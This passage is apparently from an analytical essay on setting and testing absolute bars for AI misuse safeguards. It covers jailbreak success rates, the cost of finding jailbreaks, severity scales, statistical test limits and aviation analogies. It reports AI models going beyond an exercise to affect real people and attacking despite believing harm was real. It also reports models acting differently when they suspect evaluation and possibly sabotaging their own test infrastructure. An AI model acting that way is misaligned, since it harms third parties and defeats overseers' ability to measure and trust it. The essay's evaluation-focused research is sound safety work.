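Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, against seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. With no safeguard, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time. On their own, five safeguards made no measurable difference, one cut the rate to 65%, and a separate guard model cut it to 3%. The defence therefore depended almost entirely on the guard model. Against a different attack, which used a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard model let through 19%.

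They then compared the assembled system with estimates based on each layer's separate results. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than the estimates predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

Much of the correlation between the weaker safeguards arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, 71% of the correlation disappeared. More varied safeguards may therefore help less than their designers expect.

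For alignment research more generally, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) proposes that researchers favour techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. For safeguards, this suggests that an existing system is a better baseline than a rival layer. Researchers could report how many attacks a new layer stops among those that get past the existing system. Developers can use that result, but it is still relative, and whether the whole system is good enough has to be measured separately.

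### When rankings reverse

Ranking two methods on the same test is often easier than establishing how good either one is, because the test's difficulty affects both. Researchers can also compare their results case by case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much this helps. The safeguard that cut attack success from 74% to 65% runs the model on several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and takes a vote. With 300 attempts in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. But when the researchers matched each attempt with its counterpart in the other condition, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 10,000. So the researchers could be more confident that the safeguard helped than they could be about the exact value of either success rate.

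The grading also made the absolute success rates uncertain. A human annotator checked 618 responses, mostly ones that were hard to grade automatically, and judged 494 to be successful attacks, while the automated graders counted 402. Using the human's labels raised the success rates by up to 6 points, far too little to erase the guard model's lead.

Some decisions require only a ranking. A developer who will release a model regardless should choose the stronger of two equally costly defences, even if neither is good enough. Arguments from marginal risk rely on similar reasoning.

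This case for rankings fails if the test's faults favour one method. In three clear examples on the leaderboard, researchers added a new component to an existing classifier.

| Addition | Classifier without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record-holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
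| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions raised the classifiers' scores under AutoAttack, and the first would have set a new record. Stronger attacks removed every gain and left each model scoring lower than its original classifier, so the gains were artefacts. It is less certain that the additions did harm, because the original classifiers may not have faced attacks as well suited to them.

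Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test can work if the benchmark limits which defences it accepts. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. The leaderboard therefore generally excludes defences that behave randomly, run an optimisation loop while classifying, or give an attacker no usable gradient (the signal that shows which changes to a picture would help the attack). Such defences often make the standard attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. The three additions in the table got past these restrictions, and only further attacks exposed them.

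Language-model defences are more varied and have no equally reliable standard attack. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the 12 defences they broke. A fair comparison may likewise require different attacks on each defence, developed with equal effort and skill. Relative results would then lose much of the convenience that made them attractive.

### The burden on defence papers

Requiring defences to meet an absolute bar might also discourage people from working on them at all. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that reviewers already hold defence papers to a harder standard than attack papers. An attack paper only has to show that some system fails under some conditions. Readers expect a defence to work across models, data and attackers while keeping the system useful, so one successful attack can discredit it.

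Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 in security venues (189 attack papers and 90 defence papers) but only 1.12 to 1 in AI venues (332 and 297). At NeurIPS and ICML, two leading AI conferences, defence papers outnumbered attack papers.

These counts are weak evidence that reviewers apply unequal standards. They depend heavily on which surveys Zhang included. One survey, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Defences may also be scarcer because they are harder to build. Rejection rates would be better evidence, but a count of cited papers doesn't measure them. Zhang acknowledges that the sample may not fully capture work on safety and alignment.

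The argument about the two kinds of claim seems right, and it doesn't depend on the counts. An absolute bar could make the imbalance worse, depending on how reviewers use it. If conferences published only defences that were ready for high-stakes use, very few would qualify, while attack papers would face no similar hurdle, so researchers would have even less reason to work on defences.

But a bar can also let authors claim less. Suppose a paper proposes a defence for a shopping assistant and claims that an attacker who can't see the model's internals will reach fewer than 5% of a stated set of harmful goals within 200 queries per goal. An attack that reaches a fifth of the goals in 50 queries would refute this claim, but one that needs 5,000 queries or a copy of the model's parameters would not. Without such limits, a reviewer can reasonably ask about any attack.

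Stated limits would also help address Zhang's complaint that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker. For example, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when a model learns from one record at a time. A defender whose system never trains that way could say so and concentrate on more realistic threats.

Testing a claim about an absolute level would still take more work than adding a row to a table of rival methods. Zhang also considers the view that the field needs better use of existing defences more than new papers, because many of those defences are slow, expensive or difficult to fit into real systems. If that is right, a defence with a stated use and a measured cost would be more useful to a developer than another small gain on a benchmark.

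### Early methods and finished products

The 2018 classifier got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong. A conference that required 70% robust accuracy would have rejected the paper, even though the later records were based on adversarial training. Judging a new idea by the standards of a finished product can therefore stop useful work at the start.

However, four other methods from 2019 and 2020, which were also new, score between 0% and 1.35% on the same leaderboard. Being early can excuse a small effect, which later work may enlarge, but only if the effect is real and not an artefact. Researchers therefore need to test an early method against serious attacks, even if nobody expects it to be ready for use.

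The excuse of novelty also covers only some claims. Authors can fairly say that a new method has a real effect, that it beats earlier methods when each is tested against attacks tuned to it, or that it deserves more research. They can't use its novelty to defend a claim that it makes agents secure. If a developer cites the method as a reason to release a model, the method's novelty no longer matters, because the safety of the people the model could harm depends on how well the method works now.

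There is some evidence that ordinary engineering can turn partial defences into useful ones. Adam Gleave, co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was convinced for most of that time that the problem was unsolvable. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says defenders now seem to have the advantage on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. He describes the remaining work as more a matter of engineering and business than of research breakthroughs.

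Gleave's reason is that a language model is harder to misuse than an image classifier is to fool. Slight noise can change a classifier's answer, but a jailbroken model has to interpret the attacker's request correctly and keep complying for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. If he is right, defences against jailbreaks can achieve more than the slow progress on CIFAR-10 suggests.

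FAR.AI's tests also suggest that effort matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted misuse in biology much better than in chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives work. Gleave says this is partly because developers started with biology and safeguards take roughly a year of refinement before they are ready for production.

His change of mind deserves some weight because it goes against a position he had argued for years. But it is one expert's judgement, and FAR.AI's leaderboard tests left out adaptive attacks. The Cognitive Revolution also reports that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. Gleave is less hopeful about hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests can look much the same. His optimism also doesn't extend to current open-weight models, none of which has taken FAR.AI more than a few hours to break.

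## What an absolute bar consists of

An absolute bar needs more than a percentage. Suppose a company has a chatbot that is capable enough in chemistry to be dangerous, and the company adopts this rule: "We will release the model only if we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 people without chemistry training, each trying for a week through an ordinary account, could get usable instructions for a nerve agent." This rule has the parts someone would need to apply it.

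| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usable instructions for a nerve agent | A rude reply counts as much as a weapon recipe |
| Unit | Each person who tries | Nobody knows whether "1 in 200" means messages, people or years |
| Threat model | Untrained, one week, ordinary account | Testers can pass the model by attacking it feebly |
| Number | 1 in 200 | Nothing separates a pass from a fail |
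| Confidence | 95% | Ten failed attempts could count as proof |
| Decision | No release | The company can miss the bar and carry on |

The unit is probably the easiest part to get wrong. Gray Swan's benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse reports the chance that a single attempt breaks each model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts against Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If 100 people a year did this, about 50 would succeed. Astra would therefore meet a limit of "under 2%" per attempt but far exceed the same limit per person.

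It also matters when the limit is set. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in established risk management, organisations decide how much risk is acceptable during planning, before they analyse the risks. A company that has already seen its model's score can easily find a reason to set the limit just above it.

Existing proposals differ in which parts they supply. Retraining equivalence, for example, gives unlearning an exact reference but leaves the tolerance open.

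### One in a billion

A well-known limit on a rate of harm comes from aviation. Under US and European rules for large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The European regulator's guidance explains where the number came from. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

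(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit, would have a serious accident every ten million hours on average.

The number began as a comparison with older aircraft, but regulators then fixed it, so a manufacturer can't pass just by beating a competitor. The figure of 100 was an acknowledged assumption. Engineers can at least use tests and service records to estimate how often a valve fails, whereas AI developers have to estimate how people will try to get past the safety rules.

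### From expected harm to a limit on access

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempt a similar calculation for the misuse of AI. They want a common minimum that outsiders can check, because AI companies now set their own thresholds in terms that are hard to compare. For each kind of attack, they calculate expected yearly harm as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success.

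Their fullest example is cybercrime. They start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. Password phishing, for instance, accounts for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success.

The next step is to estimate how much harm a capable model adds. The example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The estimate assumes that public access to such a model would increase phishing attempts by 20%, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. The additional harm from phishing is then 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Over all ten kinds of attack, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

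In their model, ordinary safety filters reduce this harm to $39.3 billion a year, and limiting access to vetted users reduces it to $0.32 billion. Publishing the weights doubles the original harm to $135.8 billion.

The last step is to divide the tolerable harm by the harm from public access. Anterola and colleagues take $1 billion as their benchmark, from California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The permitted exposure is then

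$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%.

A developer would have to show that identity checks, monitoring, resistance to jailbreaks and its other protections together cut the harm to 1.5% of what public access would cause.

This is a strict limit, since an extra $1 billion is only 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime. It also differs slightly from the statutory limit in SB 53, which refers to $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the figure only as an order-of-magnitude reference.

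Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for how much each form of restricted access helps. The $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, over which the permitted exposure would range from 7.4% to 0.7%.

Other uncertainties matter much less. The researchers estimate the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large companies in two ways. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs, which gives 60%. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%. Using the lower estimate would raise the permitted exposure only from 1.5% to 1.9%, because nearly three-quarters of the extra harm comes from phishing, common malware and other crimes that need less skill.

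Anterola and colleagues also propose a simpler trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens. The bar has to include a token limit because models get further with more tokens.

They require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to exceed zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with their method, the bound exceeds zero whenever at least one run succeeds. One success in ten runs gives a bound of about 0.25%, so a single run can still decide the result. Requiring the bound to exceed some small positive rate would fix this.

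The trigger also fits poorly with the harm estimate. A model that never completed the simulated attack would not set off the trigger, but by the researchers' own figures it would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the benchmark.

A comparison of two models shows why a bar needs to specify what decision follows when a model reaches it. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six, but Anthropic's policy required nothing in response because it had no threshold for cyber risk at the time.

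For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the pace of progress. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview was at 2.66 times the trend. The researchers insist on calculating the trend from fixed years because steady acceleration would otherwise raise the trend too and might never cross the limit. A comparison can work as a fixed bar, as it does in aviation, if the baseline doesn't change.

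### What it costs to find a jailbreak

A developer can also set a bar on the attacker's costs, which FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand.

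They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as explosives or hacking. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 different requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
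|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A dollar cost is easier to relate to a threat model than a success rate, since almost anyone who wants to misuse a model can afford $58. However, the figures in the last column come from two different calculations. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers divided what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they calculated a lower bound on the cost with 95% confidence.

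That bound depends on the size of the search. If n random combinations all fail, the true share that would work is probably below 3/n, so an attacker should expect to need at least n/3 tries. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would give a much higher bound for the same models. The bound also applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay less. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound of $14,200 in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for them either.

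The estimates also depend on how the attacker works. A second calculation allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. Under this calculation, an attacker who screens candidates cheaply would pay $581 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards, while one who tests every candidate in full would pay $6,200. Timm and colleagues label costs under $500 "weak" and costs over $5,000 "strong", so the same safeguards are moderate against the first attacker and strong against the second.

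Even a measure in dollars can be more reliable for ranking models than for setting an absolute level. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break under every assumption the researchers tried, with Gemini 3.1 Pro next. They conclude that for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, the figures are a meaningful comparison of difficulty but not an absolute price.

To use the cost of finding a jailbreak as a bar, someone would still have to decide how much is enough. A cost of $14,200 would stop most teenagers but few organised groups. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker can find it for free.

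### Absolute and lax

Limits on benchmark scores are among the simplest bars to check. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, set two such limits. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 items of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict the beliefs it otherwise states.

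Both limits are absolute because they don't depend on a rival's score, but they are also very lax. A model that lied on 49% of the MASK items would pass. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each restricted query, someone who kept asking would have an even chance of getting an answer within 14 queries. If it always answered the same 5% of queries and refused the rest, anyone who wanted one of those answers would get it on the first try.

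The limits supply a number and a decision, but they don't specify an attacker, and nothing connects 1 in 20 to an amount of harm. Their advantage over having no limit is that anyone can read them and object.

### Floors built from rivals' defences

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard asks developers to adopt defences already common in the industry, so that no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It does not choose a tolerable amount of harm. Timm and colleagues consider it a complex question how robust a model must be to prevent misuse, and think that a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling, whereas a minimum is much easier to set.

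The Standard resembles environmental rules that require factories to use the "best available technology", because its level depends on rivals' defences. Their requirements depend on what other factories can do, and a factory that meets them may still leave the river unsafe.

The great advantage of this requirement is that a developer can hardly call it impossible when its competitors already meet it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make it a condition of buying AI systems. The weakness is that if every developer had poor safeguards, a requirement set this way would be low, and every model might pass. Even now, a model that passes may do great harm. FAR.AI acknowledges this and says that falling short of the Standard is more informative than meeting it. It plans to raise the Standard as attacks and defences improve.

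*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, makes a broader proposal for biology, with seven recommendations. The first two would make companies' results comparable. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk and with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model then performs.

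The third recommendation is to assess safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms. The fourth and fifth call for developers to state how requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The last two would give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight when a developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

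FAR.AI has a definite test for a limited set of attacks, whereas GovAI wants evidence about everything that protects a deployed model, including access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine this evidence to help people judge whether the protection is adequate against different attackers. The seven recommendations would produce most of the information needed for that judgement, but they don't set a maximum rate of misuse for developers.

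UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* also focuses on procedure. It presents five principles as a step-by-step plan. Its rationale is that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress in many parts of machine learning.

### How bad is one jailbreak?

Some jailbreaks within a domain are much worse than others, but so far every successful one has counted the same. Companies have begun to grade them. In early July, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic was developing with partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

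Anthropic calculates a jailbreak's level by adding up scores for four things: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools is at level 0, regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it.

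The first question makes the grade relative. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high grade. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead as a measure of danger over several years. If all companies' models become better at hacking, a jailbreak that unlocks a given skill will get a lower grade, even though attackers as a group can do more damage than before.

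In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a later version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Neither scale specifies how many jailbreaks of each grade are tolerable.

CVSS suggests how a grade can become part of a bar. Under the payment card industry's security standard, a company fails an external scan if the scan finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. A similar rule for jailbreaks might forbid a release if testers find one at level 3 or above within 500 hours, and give the developer a week to fix any found later.

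### Working backwards from a tolerable harm

When the right number is unclear, a developer can start from the harm it would tolerate and calculate the success rate that this permits. One example, with invented inputs, is a model that could help with chemical attacks.

- The tolerable harm (H) is 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one every ten years.
- 100 people a year (A) seriously try to get the model's help.
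- Each makes 200 attempts (k).
- Someone who gets help has a 1% chance (f) of carrying out an attack that they could not have carried out otherwise.
- Each attack kills 20 people (h).

If every attacker got help, the expected toll would be 100 × 0.01 × 20 = 20 deaths a year. The tolerable harm is a two-hundredth of that, so the share of attackers who succeed can be at most

P = H / (A × f × h) = 0.1 / 20 = 0.5%.

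If attempts are independent, the permitted success rate per attempt is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) ≈ 0.0025%,

or about 1 in 40,000. The lowest rate in Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts, is about 120 times as high, though contestants there were attacking different targets.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Permitted successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers a year | 30 to 300 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 120,000 |
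| Attempts each | 50 to 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 |
| Deaths per attack | 5 to 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 |
| Chance of follow-through | 0.1% to 10% | 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 400,000 |

Doubling any of these inputs roughly halves the permitted rate, so the input with the widest range affects the result most. Here that is the chance of follow-through, which changes the result about a hundredfold. No jailbreak test measures this chance, which depends on how many people who want to cause harm would go on to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid arrest. The tolerable harm affects the result just as much, but it is chosen rather than estimated.

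The chance of follow-through also depends on an implicit comparison with other models. If a rival's model would give the same help, this model enables hardly any additional attacks, so the calculation permits a much higher success rate. Every developer could make that argument about every other, and none would face a meaningful limit. A fixed baseline prevents this. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

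Other safeguards can justify a looser limit. If monitoring gets each attacker banned after 20 attempts instead of 200, and banned attackers can't open new accounts, the permitted rate rises tenfold to about 1 in 4,000.

The limit of 0.5% of attackers is sounder than the limit of 1 in 40,000 attempts, because the second follows from the first only if attempts are independent. They may not be, since one person's published jailbreak could let all 100 attackers through at once. Even then, the expected harm depends only on the average share of attackers who succeed, and 0.5% becomes a limit on the chance that such a jailbreak is in circulation in a given year. A developer would do better to adopt the limit per attacker and convert it into a rate per attempt only for a particular test.

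### False precision

An obvious objection is that this presents guesswork as a precise figure. The permitted rate is 1 in 46 attempts if all four inputs in the table are at the favourable end of their ranges, and 1 in 30 million if all four are at the unfavourable end. Publishing "1 in 40,000" would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and readers tend to remember a number and forget its caveats.

A wide range can still settle some questions, although the objection is right about the single figure. A limit of 1 in 20 attempts, for example, is too lax under every combination of these inputs. Anterola and colleagues are likewise confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year, because this holds whether the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion. But they treat their result for vetted users as something to audit, because it depends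 on their unsupported estimates of how well access controls work.

Sometimes the inputs are too poor even for a range. Anterola and colleagues tried their method on biological weapons and decided not to publish a number. That seems right, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of their frequency or success rate against experience. The attempt still helped to identify what is missing, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that now stop most would-be attackers.

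But a company that releases a model without a number has still made a judgement about the risk. Suppose it releases the chemistry model from the example when 0.3% of attempts succeed. About 45% of attackers would then get help within 200 attempts, and the expected toll would be nine deaths a year. If the company thinks that estimate is absurdly high, it has to say which input is wrong and by how much, and others can then examine its reasons.

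Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure also includes a guess, the round number of 100 possible failures. Regulators can accept this guess partly because they would eventually learn from accident records if aircraft were much less safe than calculated. AI has no comparable record yet. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will help create one.

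## Whether an absolute bar can be tested

The company with the chemistry chatbot needs 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 200 untrained people could get usable nerve-agent instructions from it in a week. The most direct test is to recruit such people, give each a week and count how many succeed. Even if nobody succeeds, the company needs 598 people.

### The rule of three

If the safeguards fail in each trial with an independent probability p, the probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The company can rule out a failure rate of p, at 95% confidence, once a clean run of that length would have had at most a 5% chance of happening:

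(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on HarmBench's 400 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75%, and a perfect score on 200 requests with up to 1.5%.

| Bar | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries | 60 |
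| 1 in 200 people | 600 |
| MLCommons' "Excellent" grade, 1 in 1,000 responses | 3,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 jailbreak attempts | 120,000 |
| 1 in a million conversations | 3 million |
| Aviation's 1 in a billion flight-hours | 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

A system that meets the bar can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 people, a fifth of what the bar allows, there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 598 will succeed. The company can reduce this risk by recruiting about 950 people and allowing one success, in which case the same system passes about 75% of the time.

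Paying 598 people $30 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost about $720,000. Tests without human attackers also cost money, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on safety testers. Tests of agents can also do damage. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

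### Software that flies aircraft

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and 114 years even if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

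Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a billion more with even odds. A shorter test can justify that much confidence only if the observer had good reasons for it before the test.

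The civil aviation standard of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters trusted none of the methods for estimating them. It required good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. They preferred designs that rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, a plant's designers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has done in tests. A plant that needs more protection than that must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

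The nuclear rule would work well for AI agents. A company could assume that at least 1 in 100 prompt injections will succeed, whatever its tests show, and require a person to approve every payment an agent makes. It would then only need to show that the agent meets a bar of 1 in 100, which takes about 300 trials with no successful injections.

The number of trials is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once and three million is feasible. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had also made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether testers could trust the program that decides if each result is correct.

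### When an attacker picks the inputs

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that a program's reliability in one setting is weak evidence of its reliability in another. Engineers can at least record the inputs an aircraft receives from its sensors and pilots, whereas an attacker searches for whatever input makes the system fail.

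Suppose that 100 of a million possible prompts break a model. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss all of them about 90% of the time, and the testers will then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%, since it is 0.01%. But someone who finds one of the 100 can use it repeatedly and publish it for others. Testing a million rewordings of an old jailbreak without a failure would give a much tighter limit, but only for rewordings of that jailbreak.

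FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks is one of the few tests in which the trials were random draws. The resulting limit applies only to combinations of the 67 techniques in its collection, and adaptive attacks on published defences have succeeded largely by trying something the original tests left out.

Recruiting people partly solves the problem, because each person brings their own ideas. But the 598 recruits would still have to resemble the people who would try to make a nerve agent, who are presumably more motivated than someone earning $30 an hour. The trials also stop being independent once one attacker can copy another.

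### Ten trials to fail, 598 to pass

It takes far fewer people to show that a model misses the bar than to show that it meets it. If the company recruits only ten people and one of them succeeds, it can reject the claim that fewer than 1 in 200 would. With a model exactly at the bar, at least one of ten people would succeed only 4.9% of the time.

A real test shows the same imbalance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At 95% confidence, its true rate under those conditions was at least 11%, so 43 runs are enough to show that the model would miss a bar of 1 in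 100. Had all 43 been clean, the rate could still have been nearly 7%, so they would not have shown that the model met the bar.

The claim "No one with a week and an ordinary account can get these instructions" covers every possible attack, so one success refutes it and no list of failed attacks can prove it. To show that a model passes, a developer needs a reason to expect that untried attacks will fail too. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could provide one. If a model never learned a piece of chemistry and can't work it out or look it up, no wording of the question will extract it. The developer then has to show that those conditions hold, which is a different task from trying more prompts.

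### Models that notice the test

AI models, unlike aircraft software, might behave differently because they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of runs. Then only 120 of 3,000 clean runs give any information about ordinary use, and the highest plausible failure rate in ordinary use rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If the model suspects a test in every run, clean runs give no information about ordinary use, however many there are.

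This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for cases where behaviour did change by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. Its judge model classified 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because nobody can correct a test result for the effect without knowing its size.

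Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Test awareness can therefore make a good result nearly worthless as evidence while doing little to weaken a bad one.

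Developers also rely on models to build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the infrastructure used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage it.

### What counts as a failure

Someone also has to decide whether the model failed each trial. This is easy with image classifiers, because the label is either right or wrong. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker may type anything. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the reply contains harmful content but gives the user nothing new.

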